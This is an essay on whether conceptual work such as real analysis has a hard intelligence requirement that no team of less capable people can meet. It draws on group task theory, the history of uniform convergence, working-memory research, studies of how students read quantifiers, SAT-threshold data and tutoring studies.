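# Hard intelligence requirements: whether teams of less capable people can do conceptual work such as real analysis

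## What does it mean to say that a task has a hard intelligence requirement?

A task has a hard intelligence requirement if it needs at least one person above a certain level of ability, and no number of people below that level can substitute. One view is that some conceptual work has such a requirement. Typing does not, since ten average typists produce roughly ten times as many pages in a day as one. But ten people who cannot follow a mathematical proof may not be able to produce one, and it is disputable whether a thousand would do any better. In work with a hard requirement, less able colleagues can still speed up an able person by looking up results or doing routine calculations, but they cannot replace that person, so an organisation gets no further than its smartest member.

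Real analysis is the rigorous theory of limits, continuity and convergence that underlies calculus. It is a convenient test case because a proof is either valid or not, so judging one depends little on taste.

A task has a hard requirement when there is some level of individual ability such that every team whose members all fall below it fails, whatever the team's size, time or organisation. The requirement is soft when ability makes the task cheaper or faster but more people or more time can replace it. A capable worker is someone who could do the task alone, given enough time. An assistant could not, but can take over parts of a capable worker's load. ("Enough time" has to mean something like a working life. Almost anyone might stumble on a short proof in a long enough eternity, and a definition that made everyone capable would leave nothing to argue about.)

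"Intelligence" here means ability at the task, however the person acquired it. IQ is one rough measure of that ability. In the Physics Forums thread *Can Multiple 100 IQ Individuals Solve a 150 IQ Problem*, ZMacZ asked how many people with an IQ of 100 it would take to solve a problem that needs an IQ of 150. Other users objected that IQ only estimates how well someone learns. The objection is fair, because a score ranks a person against other people, problems don't have scores, and someone with a very high IQ who has never studied analysis won't be able to prove its theorems right away. But as ZMacZ went on to say, the question doesn't depend on IQ. It is whether a group can solve a problem that none of its members can solve alone.

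### Two curves

A task has a hard intelligence requirement if a team whose members all fall below some level of ability has no chance of success, however large the team is. If the requirement is soft, adding people of the same ability raises the team's chance of success. Weaker members need a larger team, perhaps a much larger one, but a large enough team will succeed.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, proposes thinking about every task through curves like these, with one curve for adding people, one for adding speed and one for adding quality of thought. The post's example is finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner.

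The soft curve and the hard curve can look identical for small teams, so experiments on small groups may not distinguish them. Suppose each member has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on the key idea, and the team would recognize the idea when it appeared. A team of ten would succeed about 1% of the time, and a team of five thousand more than 99% of the time. Someone who watched a few dozen teams of ten would probably see them all fail, and might wrongly conclude that adding people doesn't help.

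The claim that a task has a hard intelligence requirement is about teams in which every member is less capable than the task requires. A team with one capable member doesn't test the claim, because that person could do the task alone. *Problem Solving When Groups Perform Better Than Teammates* defines "collective intelligence" as a group's ability to find a solution when its members alone cannot. In those terms, people who believe in hard requirements think that groups have no collective intelligence for certain tasks.

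A task that nobody can do alone does not necessarily have a hard intelligence requirement, though. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of making a pencil, which draws on many separate skills that each take a long time to learn. Perhaps no single person could master them all, but factories can make pencils without employing a genius because each skill is within somebody's reach. The disputed tasks seem to require greater ability rather than a wider range of skills.

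### Where the claim appears

The idea is at least four centuries old. In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo answered an opponent who had cited a crowd of authorities against him by saying that "reasoning is like racing, and not like hauling". More horses can haul more sacks, but a single Arabian outruns a hundred plough horses. The analogy gives only limited support for a hard requirement, because plough horses still finish the course. It suggests that adding slow reasoners doesn't make a group faster, but leaves open whether they would reach the same place given enough time.

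Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, separated the two ideas in *Hitting the High Notes* (2005), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. Students in a Yale programming course had reported their hours on twelve assignments. The times ranged from 4 to 77 hours, with an average of about 21, and Spolsky inferred that programmers differ in productivity by a factor of five or ten. That difference implies only a soft requirement, because five slower programmers could replace one fast one, though they would have to spend time coordinating. Spolsky also wrote that "Five Antonio Salieris won't produce Mozart's Requiem," making the stronger claim that mediocre programmers never match the best ones however long they work.

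The Yale figures don't support that stronger claim. If anything, they count against it, because the student who took 77 hours finished in the top quarter of the class for that assignment. Spolsky's evidence for the ceiling is a set of examples, including the iPod and an episode of *Seinfeld*, and a sceptic can always say that the apparent ceiling in these cases depends on how quality is judged.

Eric Sink (2005) liked Spolsky's musical metaphor and extended it by pointing out that if the tenor part has a high B, adding baritones only makes the choir louder. He also thought Spolsky gave harmony too little credit. The metaphor is persuasive because two singers who can each get halfway to a high B can't combine to sing it. Much of the dispute is about whether a proof, like a high note, is out of reach for a group if no member could produce it alone.

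More recently the claim has tended to appear in passing, in arguments about whether corporations already count as superintelligent. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* supposes that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by Robert Miles, uses the strategy game StarCraft, in which several reasonably good players sharing one army still lose to a single very good one. Neither example establishes a hard requirement. The physicists are a thought experiment, and the lost match shows only that this team was worse than its opponent. A larger or better-organized team might have won.

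The clearest written statement of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom contrasts a loosely integrated collective of many minds with a single mind that thinks better thoughts, and suggests that the single mind might be able to solve some problems that the collective could not. These would be problems with many interdependent parts, which "do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps" and which might require new concepts too deep for the collective's members.

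Interdependence prevents decomposition, the splitting of a task into parts that people can do separately and then combine. Without verifiable steps, a team also lacks recognition, the ability to tell a correct answer or a promising step from a wrong one once somebody has proposed it. The team therefore cannot make many guesses and keep the good ones.

Bostrom tentatively suggests that these problems include some kinds of art and strategy, perhaps some scientific breakthroughs, and philosophy. He doesn't list mathematics, and a written proof fits the description rather badly because a trained reader can check it line by line. If real analysis has a hard requirement, it presumably comes from the difficulty of finding a proof or from the ability needed to check one.

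### Steiner's task types

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine, and three of the types matter here.

| Type | What sets the group's result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of what the members do | Tug of war |
| Disjunctive | The best member, if the others accept the answer | Solving a puzzle |
| Conjunctive | The worst member, or the weakest step | Roped mountaineers reaching a summit |

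In another type of task, called compensatory, the group averages its members' judgements. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a class guessing the temperature of its room, where the average is likely to beat most of the individual guesses because high and low errors cancel. This doesn't work for proofs, because wrong proofs can't be averaged into a correct one.

*Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) uses a research team proving a theorem as an example of a disjunctive task, and *The Insensitive Ruins It All* uses the example of a group solving a mathematical problem. If they are right, a team can do no better than its best member, which nearly settles whether a team of less capable people could do such work. But calling these tasks disjunctive presupposes that they are unitary, meaning that a group must do them as a whole, and it is an open question whether proving a theorem is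 unitary.

Suppose a theorem follows from ten lemmas (smaller results), and each of ten people can prove a different one. The team can then prove the theorem, although no member could have proved it alone. Proving each lemma is a disjunctive task, because only one person has to succeed, while proving the theorem is conjunctive, because every lemma is needed. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, makes the related point that matching people to parts can help with a conjunctive task when the task is divisible.

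So, more precisely, a task has a hard intelligence requirement for a team if it includes a step that no member can do and that the team cannot break down any further. ZMacZ similarly argued that solving a task requires understanding each of its components, and that a group can succeed where each member alone would have missed one.

Even when somebody finds the step, the group still has to recognise that it is correct. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a paper on teams of AI models, defines a disjunctive task as one in which one member has to discover a valid solution and the group then has to recognise it as valid. A group of people who cannot follow proofs could reject a correct one.

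### Four things "cannot" might mean

People who say that a team of less able members cannot do a task might mean any of the following claims, listed from strongest to weakest.

- The absolute version: no such team could ever do it, with any number of people and any amount of time. This is a hard requirement in the strict sense, and a single success refutes it, however slow.
- The practical version: no team that anyone could afford would do it. Strictly speaking the requirement is soft, at a price nobody will pay.
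- The outside-method version: a team could do it if someone above the line handed over a method, such as a list of lemmas or a procedure to follow, but could not find the method unaided.
- The understanding version: a team could produce a correct result, but no member would understand it.

The absolute version is hard to defend for proofs. People who can follow simple rules can write out every possible string of symbols in order and test each one against the rules of logic, so they will eventually find a formal proof if one exists. But the search would take far longer than their lifetimes, so the practical version matters more to anyone running an organisation. The practical version is also harder to define, because what counts as affordable changes with wages and tools.

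The understanding version concedes that a team of less capable people could produce the result, and claims only that none of them would understand it. How much this concedes depends on what the result is for. An engineer who only needs to know that a series converges can use a proof that nobody understands, but a research group that wants to extend the proof probably needs someone who understands it.

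### Learning, applying, checking and originating

"Doing real analysis" is vague in a similar way. One example is the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Learning it means working through the textbook proof until the reasoning makes sense. Applying it means using it to show that a particular function has a highest point. Checking means judging whether someone else's attempted proof is valid, which includes noticing when it is circular. Originating means finding the proof when no book contains it, and often the definitions too. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, for example, had to settle what "continuous" should mean before they could prove much about it.

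The minimum intelligence required may differ for each of these, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to the others. Originating may not always require the most, because people sometimes do it by luck. According to Galileo, the first inventor of the telescope was an ordinary spectacle maker who happened to look through two lenses at once. Chance was enough because anyone who looked through the lenses could see that they worked. Someone who wrote down a correct proof by accident but couldn't check it would gain nothing, because they wouldn't know it was correct.

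### What a fair test holds fixed

A test for a hard intelligence requirement has to start by measuring what each team member can do alone. When another user on Physics Forums quoted research in which teams with higher average IQs did little better than other teams, ZMacZ asked whether the tasks included any that the lower scorers could not have solved by themselves. If there were no such tasks, the result isn't evidence for or against hard requirements.

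After that, the test has to fix the time, training, tools, books and outside advice that the team gets, because any of these can add ability that the team did not start with. After five years of study, the team's members may no longer be below the line. Bostrom allows for this by making an exception for collectives that first amplify their own intelligence. A textbook is advice from capable workers, so a team that has one is not originating anything in it. Software that verifies proofs does the work of recognizing a correct one, and an AI model that could write the proof is itself a capable worker.

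Even the news that a solution exists might count as help. Galileo heard in Venice that a Fleming had made a glass that brought distant things near, and he worked out how on his first night back in Padua. He reasoned that one lens could not do it but two might, and that the only pair left to try was a convex lens with a concave one. Galileo insisted that the news had only made him want to think about the problem, but it may have helped more than that. A team that knows a theorem is true and that a one-page proof exists can stop looking for counterexamples and abandon any approach that runs to fifty pages.

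A team can fail because its members quarrelled or ignored the one person who was right, when another team of the same people might have succeeded. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often confused what groups accomplish with what they are able to accomplish. A failure rules out only the team size, amount of time and way of organising that were tried, whereas one clean success by people below the line refutes the absolute version for that task.

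## What makes real analysis difficult to divide among several people?

In school calculus, students see from a graph that a curve has no gaps and then differentiate it. In real analysis, they have to define "no gaps" precisely and prove whatever they conclude from it. *On Teaching Analysis* (2014), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers telling first-year students that in a sense the whole course rests on one new assumption about numbers. The assumption is that any collection of numbers with an upper bound has a lowest upper bound. From this and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and order, students have to prove even obvious-looking facts, such as that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converges to 0.

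Pictures are an unreliable guide in real analysis. Azara Blog's *Why is Analysis 1 hard?* (2005) reports a talk by Tom Körner, also at Cambridge, about a function that equals 1 when x² is less than 2 and −1 when x² is more than 2. If the number line contained only fractions, this function would be continuous, yet it would go from 1 to −1 without passing through 0. The jump comes at the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. So the "obvious" fact that a continuous curve can't change sign without crossing zero holds for the real numbers but not for the fractions, even though the two number lines look the same.

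Real analysis is the usual example of work with a hard intelligence requirement because many beginners can't find the proofs of its first theorems, even though these proofs are short and need little background. Gowers thinks that many of them "really are easy", in the sense that someone who keeps doing the obvious thing will reach the end. If he is right, beginners may struggle because of the way the quantities in a proof depend on one another, since neither length nor specialist knowledge would explain the difficulty.

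### Continuity

A function f is continuous at a point a if f(x) stays as close to f(a) as anyone could ask, provided that x is close enough to a. To make this exact, mathematicians call the permitted error ε (epsilon) and the distance that counts as "close enough" δ (delta). For every ε above 0, there must be a δ above 0 such that whenever x is within δ of a, f(x) is within ε of f(a). In symbols, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is":

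∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x: if |x − a| < δ, then |f(x) − f(a)| < ε.

The function x² equals 9 at x = 3. The error x² − 9 equals (x − 3)(x + 3), and x + 3 is less than 7 when x is within 1 of 3. So δ can be the smaller of ε/7 and 1.

The order of the phrases matters. Because δ comes after ε, a smaller ε can have a smaller δ. If the definition began "there is a δ such that for every ε", a single δ would have to work for every ε, and only functions that are constant near a would satisfy it.

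### Pointwise and uniform convergence

The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous for x from 0 to 1, but their limit has a jump. The powers of x approach 0 when x is less than 1 and all equal 1 when x is exactly 1, so the limit is 0 everywhere except at the right-hand end, where it is 1.

The closer x is to 1, the more slowly xⁿ shrinks. Bringing xⁿ below 0.1 takes n = 22 when x is 0.9, 230 when x is 0.99, and 2302 when x is 0.999. When x is 0.9999, xⁿ is still about 0.79 at n = 2302. No single n works for every x below 1, even though each x has an n that works for it.

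Mathematicians distinguish two kinds of convergence to deal with this. Write fₙ for the nth function in a sequence and f for the limit.

- Pointwise convergence: for every ε > 0 and for every x, there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence: for every ε > 0, there is an N such that for every x, |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N.

The definitions of pointwise and uniform convergence differ only in whether "for every x" comes before or after "there is an N". In pointwise convergence N can depend on x, while in uniform convergence one N must work for every x. On [0, 1], the powers of x converge pointwise but not uniformly.

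### Splitting the proof

If a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly, its limit f is also continuous. The standard proof takes any point a and any ε > 0 and divides the permitted error, ε, into three parts.

1. The convergence is uniform, so the sequence contains a function g that is within ε/3 of f at every x.
2. The function g is continuous, so there is a δ such that g(x) is within ε/3 of g(a) whenever x is within δ of a.
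3. For any such x, go from f(x) to g(x), from g(x) to g(a), and from g(a) to f(a). Each move changes the value by less than ε/3, so f(x) is within ε of f(a).

In symbols, |f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(a)| + |g(a) − f(a)| < ε.

Three people could do this work separately. Ann finds g and doesn't need to know about δ. Ben takes g from her and finds δ without knowing about f, and Cara adds up three numbers.

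The difficulty is in writing their instructions. If Ann is told to find a function within ε/3 of f "at x" instead of "at every x", pointwise convergence is enough for her task, but the team can waste any amount of effort on the proof. For example, they might try to prove that the limit of the powers of x is continuous at 1, which is false, using ε = 0.3. Ann looks at x = 0.9 and offers x²², which is within 0.1 of the limit there. Ben calculates that x²² stays within 0.1 of 1 only when x is within about 0.0048 of 1, which rules out 0.9. Ann then tries x = 0.996, but x²² is still about 0.92 there, so she needs the 575th power. Ben's δ then shrinks to about 0.00018, which rules out 0.996.

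They could go on like this forever without either making a mistake in their own part. Ann's choice of g depends on x, x has to be within δ of 1, and Ben's δ depends on g. Somebody has to think about g, x and δ together to see that the plan is circular. Once somebody has seen this and written "at every x", the rest of the work is easy to divide.

Even some of the planning can be routine. *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements* (Selden and Selden, 1995) describes a "proof framework", an outline that a person can write from a theorem's formal statement without understanding the concepts in it. The outline for proving that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3 starts with "Let ε be a number > 0", leaves a blank for the value of δ, supposes that x is within δ of 3, leaves another blank, and ends with "Therefore |x² − 9| < ε". A clerk could write this outline, and somebody good at algebra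 could fill in the blanks.

The skeleton for the three-part proof would look much the same, and the idea of going through g would be one of the blanks to fill in. Gowers might call that step obvious, since the only facts available are about functions like g. A beginner may not know which facts are available, or may put the right ones in the wrong order.

### How long it took to find the condition

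Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse* stated that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. The modern version of the theorem requires the convergence to be uniform. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions", and gave the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … as an example. Every term is continuous, but the sum equals x/2 until x reaches π, where it drops by π.

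Abel's series showed that Cauchy's theorem lacked a condition, but not what the condition was. According to *"Algebraic truths" vs "geometric fantasies"*, Christoph Gudermann introduced the concept of uniform convergence in papers of 1838, and Karl Weierstrass learned it from a semester of Gudermann's lectures. Weierstrass had important results by the early 1840s, but they stayed in manuscript and influenced nobody at the time. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes each isolated a version of the condition later in the 1840s. Cauchy returned to the theorem only in 1853, after what *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) calls a curious silence, and stated it with a modified condition that excluded examples like Abel's. The notation took even longer to settle. *On the history of epsilontics* (2015) dates Eduard Heine's ε-δ definition of uniform continuity to 1872, and Otto Stolz's textbook setting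 out Weierstrass's analysis in that language to 1885.

Strong mathematicians took decades to find and agree on a condition that now fits in one line, which is some evidence that coming up with it needed unusual ability. But the delay exaggerates the difficulty, because nobody seems to have worked on the problem continuously for thirty years, and people who might have used Weierstrass's results never saw them. Several people found the condition, so it didn't need a unique genius. But all of them were able mathematicians, and the episode includes no team of weaker ones who tried and failed.

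Some historians deny that Cauchy made the mistake. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson developed a rigorous theory of infinitesimals, numbers closer to zero than any nonzero ordinary number, and used it to reinterpret Cauchy. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) explains that Robinson took the 1821 theorem to require convergence only at ordinary points, which makes it false without further assumptions, and the 1853 version to require convergence at infinitesimal points as well, which makes it true. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) describes the controversy as essentially about which condition Cauchy had in mind in 1821. If Cauchy already meant the stronger one, then Abel misread the theorem rather than refuting it.

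The powers of x illustrate the stronger condition. If n is infinitely large and x is 1 − 1/n, then x is infinitely close to 1, but xⁿ is about 0.37, which is not close to 0. The powers therefore fail to converge at that point.

Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, point out that Cauchy's condition uses a single variable x, whereas the usual definition of uniform convergence needs a pair of variables. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) adds that Cauchy's procedures involve no alternation of "for every" and "there is". If both papers are right, the work that took so long was partly translation into new language, and the number of things a person has to keep track of depends on the notation as well as the theorem.

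Undergraduates now learn uniform convergence in a first or second course on analysis. Their lecturers give them the definition with its phrases already in the right order, along with the example of xⁿ, which converges pointwise but not uniformly on [0, 1]. Learning the concept takes less ability than originating it did.

### How many variables a person can hold in mind

The psychologist Graeme Halford has given the best-developed account of why some thinking might be hard to divide. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, propose measuring the difficulty of a step by the number of interacting variables a person has to consider at once. Choosing a restaurant according to how much money you have involves two variables. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, there are three. If hunger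 changes the effect of both, there are four. They put the human limit at about four, though estimates vary somewhat. The length of a task doesn't count towards the limit, so counting peas in a box is well within it because each step is easy, even though there are many steps.

One of their examples shows how dividing information can destroy some of it. John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Two clerks could split these facts, one recording who played which game and the other recording where each game took place. They could recover all three facts by combining their lists. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, the combined lists imply that John did too, which is false. Neither clerk has made an error, and neither can detect the problem alone. Giving every event its own label would solve the problem, but whoever assigns the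 labels has to look at person, game and place together.

Halford and colleagues discuss a weekday puzzle in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to critics. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday, but most people find the puzzle surprisingly hard. If you number the days from Sunday as 1 and call tomorrow x, it becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which a schoolchild can solve one step at a time. Halford and colleagues argue that the mental load comes from planning the steps, because you have to grasp the structure of the whole problem before you can plan them.

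A task could have a hard intelligence requirement if its parts interact in more ways than any team member can hold in mind. No member could then plan how to divide it, even if all of them could do the resulting pieces. Adding more people with the same limit wouldn't help, since ten people who can each hold three variables in mind do not add up to one person who can hold four. Halford and colleagues say that a person who can't represent the structure of a task can't develop a strategy for it without being taught one. They were writing about individuals, so the extension to teams is an inference.

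*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested the limit experimentally. Each problem showed bar graphs of invented results on an everyday topic. The 30 participants, academic staff and graduate students with experience of reading this sort of data, had to complete a sentence so that it described the graphs correctly. In a simple problem, the graphs might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Harder problems added variables, up to five in all. Each variable altered the effects of the others, so participants couldn't interpret them one at a time. The researchers also tried to keep the number of bars and the amount of text equal in the comparisons that mattered, so that harder problems would not simply contain more to read.

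Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, participants did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, says that confidence also fell and quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information." Halford and colleagues describe an earlier survey with similar results in their 1998 article. They asked thirty academics to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

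The experiment is good evidence that people have a limit when a problem is unfamiliar and they can't break it up, but much weaker evidence that mathematics has a hard intelligence requirement. The participants were all experienced, and all had trouble at about the same point. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, likewise gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. If the limit is that similar for everyone, strong mathematicians have it too and must get around it somehow.

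Halford and colleagues explain that people combine several variables into one unit, a process they call conceptual chunking. For example, speed relates distance to time, but a driver reads it as one number on a dial. Acceleration can then be a change in speed over time, and force can be mass times acceleration, so physicists reach complicated ideas without handling more than four things at once. But the relations inside a chunk become temporarily inaccessible, just as the dial doesn't show what happens to speed if the distance doubles.

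Mathematicians have a chunk for uniform convergence, which is the distance between two functions. The distance between fₙ and f is the largest gap between them over all x. (Strictly, it is the lowest upper bound of the gaps, because there may be no largest one.) fₙ converges uniformly to f if that distance shrinks to 0 as n grows. This definition of convergence doesn't mention x, so nobody has to work out where x belongs in the order of the variables. For the powers of x, the distance is 1 for every n, so the convergence isn't uniform. With this chunk, Ann's instructions become "find a function at a distance of less than ε/3 from f", which is hard to get wrong.

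The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone complained that chunking and segmentation (breaking a task into steps) were "theoretical loopholes" that let Halford and colleagues explain away any result that didn't fit their theory. If somebody handles six variables, the theory's defenders can always say that the person must have chunked some of them. Halford and colleagues answered that their theory has a rule to prevent this, which is that people can't process interacting sources of information one after another. For example, you can check whether 4/8 equals 12/24 by doing two divisions and comparing the answers, but to see why that works you have to understand how all four numbers are related.

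That answer defends the theory, but a team of less able people might still be able to do the work, because the person who understands the relation doesn't have to be on the team. Someone else may have invented the chunk long ago and put it in a textbook. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* mentions a reasoning test that became feasible even for people with low IQs once they could deal with each rule separately. The test's designers had separated the rules for them. On this account, a hard requirement applies to whoever first finds a good way to split or chunk the problem, but may not apply to anyone afterwards.

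### How students read "for every" and "there is"

Ed Dubinsky and Olga Yiparaki (2000) studied how students interpret statements whose meaning depends on the order of a few phrases. They used two mathematical statements and nine everyday ones, for example that every pot has a cover, or that there is a fertiliser for all plants. According to the summary in Dawkins and Roh's *Assessing the Influence of Syntax, Semantics, and Pragmatics in Student Interpretation* (2019), students often interpreted the everyday statements from what they knew about the world, sometimes ignoring the wording, and had more trouble with the mathematical ones. Students found "for every … there is" easier than "there is … for every", and tended to read vague statements in the easier way. Reading the definition of uniform convergence in the easier way turns it into pointwise convergence.

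Dubinsky and Yiparaki then tried teaching the difference as a game, whose rules Vroom (2022) explains in *A functional perspective on student thinking about the grammar of multiply quantified statements*. One player chooses the "for every" values and tries to make the statement false, while the other chooses the "there is" values and tries to make it true. They move in the order in which the phrases appear. With the powers of x, the player who picks n can always win if they see x first, but always loses if they have to pick n first. Some students saw that changing the order of play could change the winner. At least one objected that these rules were not "in the statement", which is fair, because the meaning of the order is a convention that mathematicians have to learn.

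Piatek-Jimenez (2010), in *Students' Interpretations of Mathematical Statements Involving Quantification*, interviewed six undergraduates in the last month of a course on proof. One pair of statements has almost the same structure as the two kinds of convergence. The true one says that for every positive number k, there is a whole number M bigger than 1/k, so M can be larger when k is tiny. The false one says that there is a whole number M that is bigger than 1/k for every positive number k, so a single M would have to work for every k. All six students read the true statement correctly. Four read the false one correctly at some point, but only one still did by the end, and three decided that the order of "for every" and "there is" made no difference. None of the six correctly read a statement with three such phrases, which is fewer than the definition of uniform convergence contains.

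These mistakes affect judging proofs as well as finding them. Selden and Selden asked 61 students on a similar course to rewrite informal mathematical statements so that every "for all" and "there is" was explicit. The students succeeded in 8.5% of attempts with simplified calculus statements and 5% with statements from real textbooks. Selden and Selden argue that students who can't do this can't reliably judge whether a proof proves the theorem it is supposed to prove. Ann, Ben and Cara might therefore accept their circular plan, and asking more classmates to check it might not help much.

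But the students' results partly reflect lack of practice. Piatek-Jimenez notes that the lecturer had shown the class only two mathematical "there is … for all" statements all semester. Dawkins and Roh surveyed students in six proof courses before and after teaching, and found that they paid more attention to the wording afterwards. *How Transition Students Relearn School Mathematics to Construct Multiply Quantified Statements* (2022) describes a five-week unit that guided students in building definitions of convergence and continuity, which beginners struggle with, from parts they could investigate separately.

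## Is there a minimum ability below which individuals fail?

The claim that no team of weaker people can do real analysis assumes that some people can't do it alone, however long they try. The best-known attempt to find a minimum ability used university grades.

### Student records at the University of Oregon

Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics*, compared five years of University of Oregon students' grades with their scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test whose mathematics section is scored from 200 to 800. They counted students as successful if they averaged more than 3.5 in the advanced courses of their own subject, where an A is worth 4 and a B is worth 3. PhD programmes require roughly that average. For mathematics, they used only the rigorous courses that students take to prepare for graduate school.

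No mathematics or physics student who scored below about 600 on the mathematics section succeeded. Some who scored 600 or higher did, but students probably needed a score well above 700 to have an even chance. A score of 600 puts a student above about 75% of test takers and, on a rougher estimate, 85% of the whole population.

In a companion paper covering twelve subjects, *Data Mining the University* (2010), Hsu and Schombert found no similar threshold in economics, biology, chemistry, history or sociology, among others. In most subjects, some students with below-average SAT scores still averaged 3.5 or even 4.0, perhaps because they worked very hard, but hard work didn't seem to be enough in mathematics and physics.

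But the sample contained only 60 mathematics graduates and 77 physics graduates. If their scores were roughly bell-shaped, about thirty scored below 600. If there were no threshold and grades simply rose with scores, about as steeply as they did across the two subjects as a whole, about three of those thirty should have averaged more than 3.5. None did, which is mildly surprising, but Hsu and Schombert chose 600 after looking at the graph, and any such graph has some score below which nobody succeeded. They themselves call the evidence "modest".

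They also point out that many students start the physics courses and then change subject, while few mathematics students attempt the rigorous courses. This selection could bias the results in either direction. The low scorers who stay are probably unusually determined, which makes low scores look like less of a handicap than they are. Others may have left after a bad first year when they could have succeeded with two more years, which would make low scores look like more of a handicap than they are.

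### A cliff or a steep slope

To get more data, Hsu and Schombert looked at 826 grades from a year-long calculus-based physics course and found almost the same threshold. They explained how it could arise without any sudden change in what students can do. The chance of an A in any one term rose smoothly with SAT score. But to average above 3.5, a student typically needs at least 8 As in 16 advanced courses, and the chance of that falls much faster than the chance of a single A as SAT scores drop.

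| Chance of an A in each course | Chance of at least 8 As in 16 courses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.006% |

A student with a 20% chance of an A is half as likely to get one as a student with a 40% chance, but only 1/256 as likely to get eight in a row, if the grades are independent. On a graph, this would look like a sharp drop in ability, even though the weaker student sometimes does A-grade work.

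The calculation probably makes the slope too steep, because it treats everyone with the same SAT score as having the same chance of an A in every course. Some low scorers are better at mathematics than their scores suggest, and they will tend to get A's in many courses. So a larger sample should contain a few exceptions.

Psychologists at the University of Minnesota repeated the comparison in *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* (2024), using 628 mathematics students and 526 physics students from 31 colleges. Two mathematics students (0.3%) and nine physics students (1.7%) scored below 600 and still averaged more than 3.5. The psychologists thought these numbers were small enough to confirm the earlier finding.

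Those percentages are misleading, because most of the students had scored well above 600 and so could not have been examples of success with a low score. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about fifty students in each subject scored below 600, and about 4% of them succeeded in mathematics and nearly 20% in physics. Probably between a third and a half of all the physics students succeeded, so a low score was a serious handicap in physics but far from disqualifying. The mathematics result is closer to a strict minimum, though two successes out of fifty are too few to distinguish a minimum from a steep fall in the chance of success.

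The psychologists also examined 47,238 students' first attempts at organic chemistry, a course with a reputation for being difficult. The share who got an A was 3% among those who scored below 400 on SAT mathematics, 6% in the 400s, 10% in the 500s, 17% in the 600s and 28% at 700 or above. The psychologists concluded that there was no score below which the chance of success fell to zero.

However, a smooth slope on the graph doesn't rule out a minimum ability for learning analysis. The SAT measures mathematical ability imperfectly, and a student can have a bad day, so some people above the minimum would still get low scores. The graph would then show a slope even if the cutoff in ability were sharp. People who learn analysis despite low scores therefore refute a minimum SAT score, but not necessarily a minimum ability.

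Grades are also an imperfect measure of understanding. The average grade in Oregon's advanced mathematics and physics courses was about 3.2, so a student could score below 3.5 and still be typical of the class. Someone with a B in analysis has presumably followed most of the proofs. Reaching 3.5, the level needed for graduate school, takes more ability than learning what uniform convergence means, but probably less than originating the concept, a skill no exam tests.

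### Whether teaching moves the line

Hsu and Schombert don't say whether a low SAT score reflects a lasting limit or poor preparation. They suggest that if the cause is poor preparation, a year of school mathematics before university might help.

The most famous answer comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed in 1984 that individual tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student past 98% of a normal class. Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, in Education Next, traces the figure to experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who taught children probability or map-making for three weeks. The tutored children did score two standard deviations higher than children taught as a class, but they also had extra time, specially trained tutors, and a quiz after each unit, with corrections and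 another quiz for those who did badly.

A third group was taught by a method called mastery learning, which used the quizzes and corrections without the tutor, and scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the ordinary class. So about half of Bloom's effect came from making sure children understood one unit before starting the next.

Other studies find much smaller effects. A 1982 review that von Hippel cites put the average effect of tutoring at 0.33 standard deviations, and a 2020 review put it at 0.37. A handbook from the AEFP, an association of education policy researchers, gives an average of 0.29 across 96 randomised trials. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 282 randomised trials and found effects only a third to a half as large in the studies most like big American programmes. One such programme, in Nashville,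 tutored nearly 7,000 students and had no effect on their mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*.

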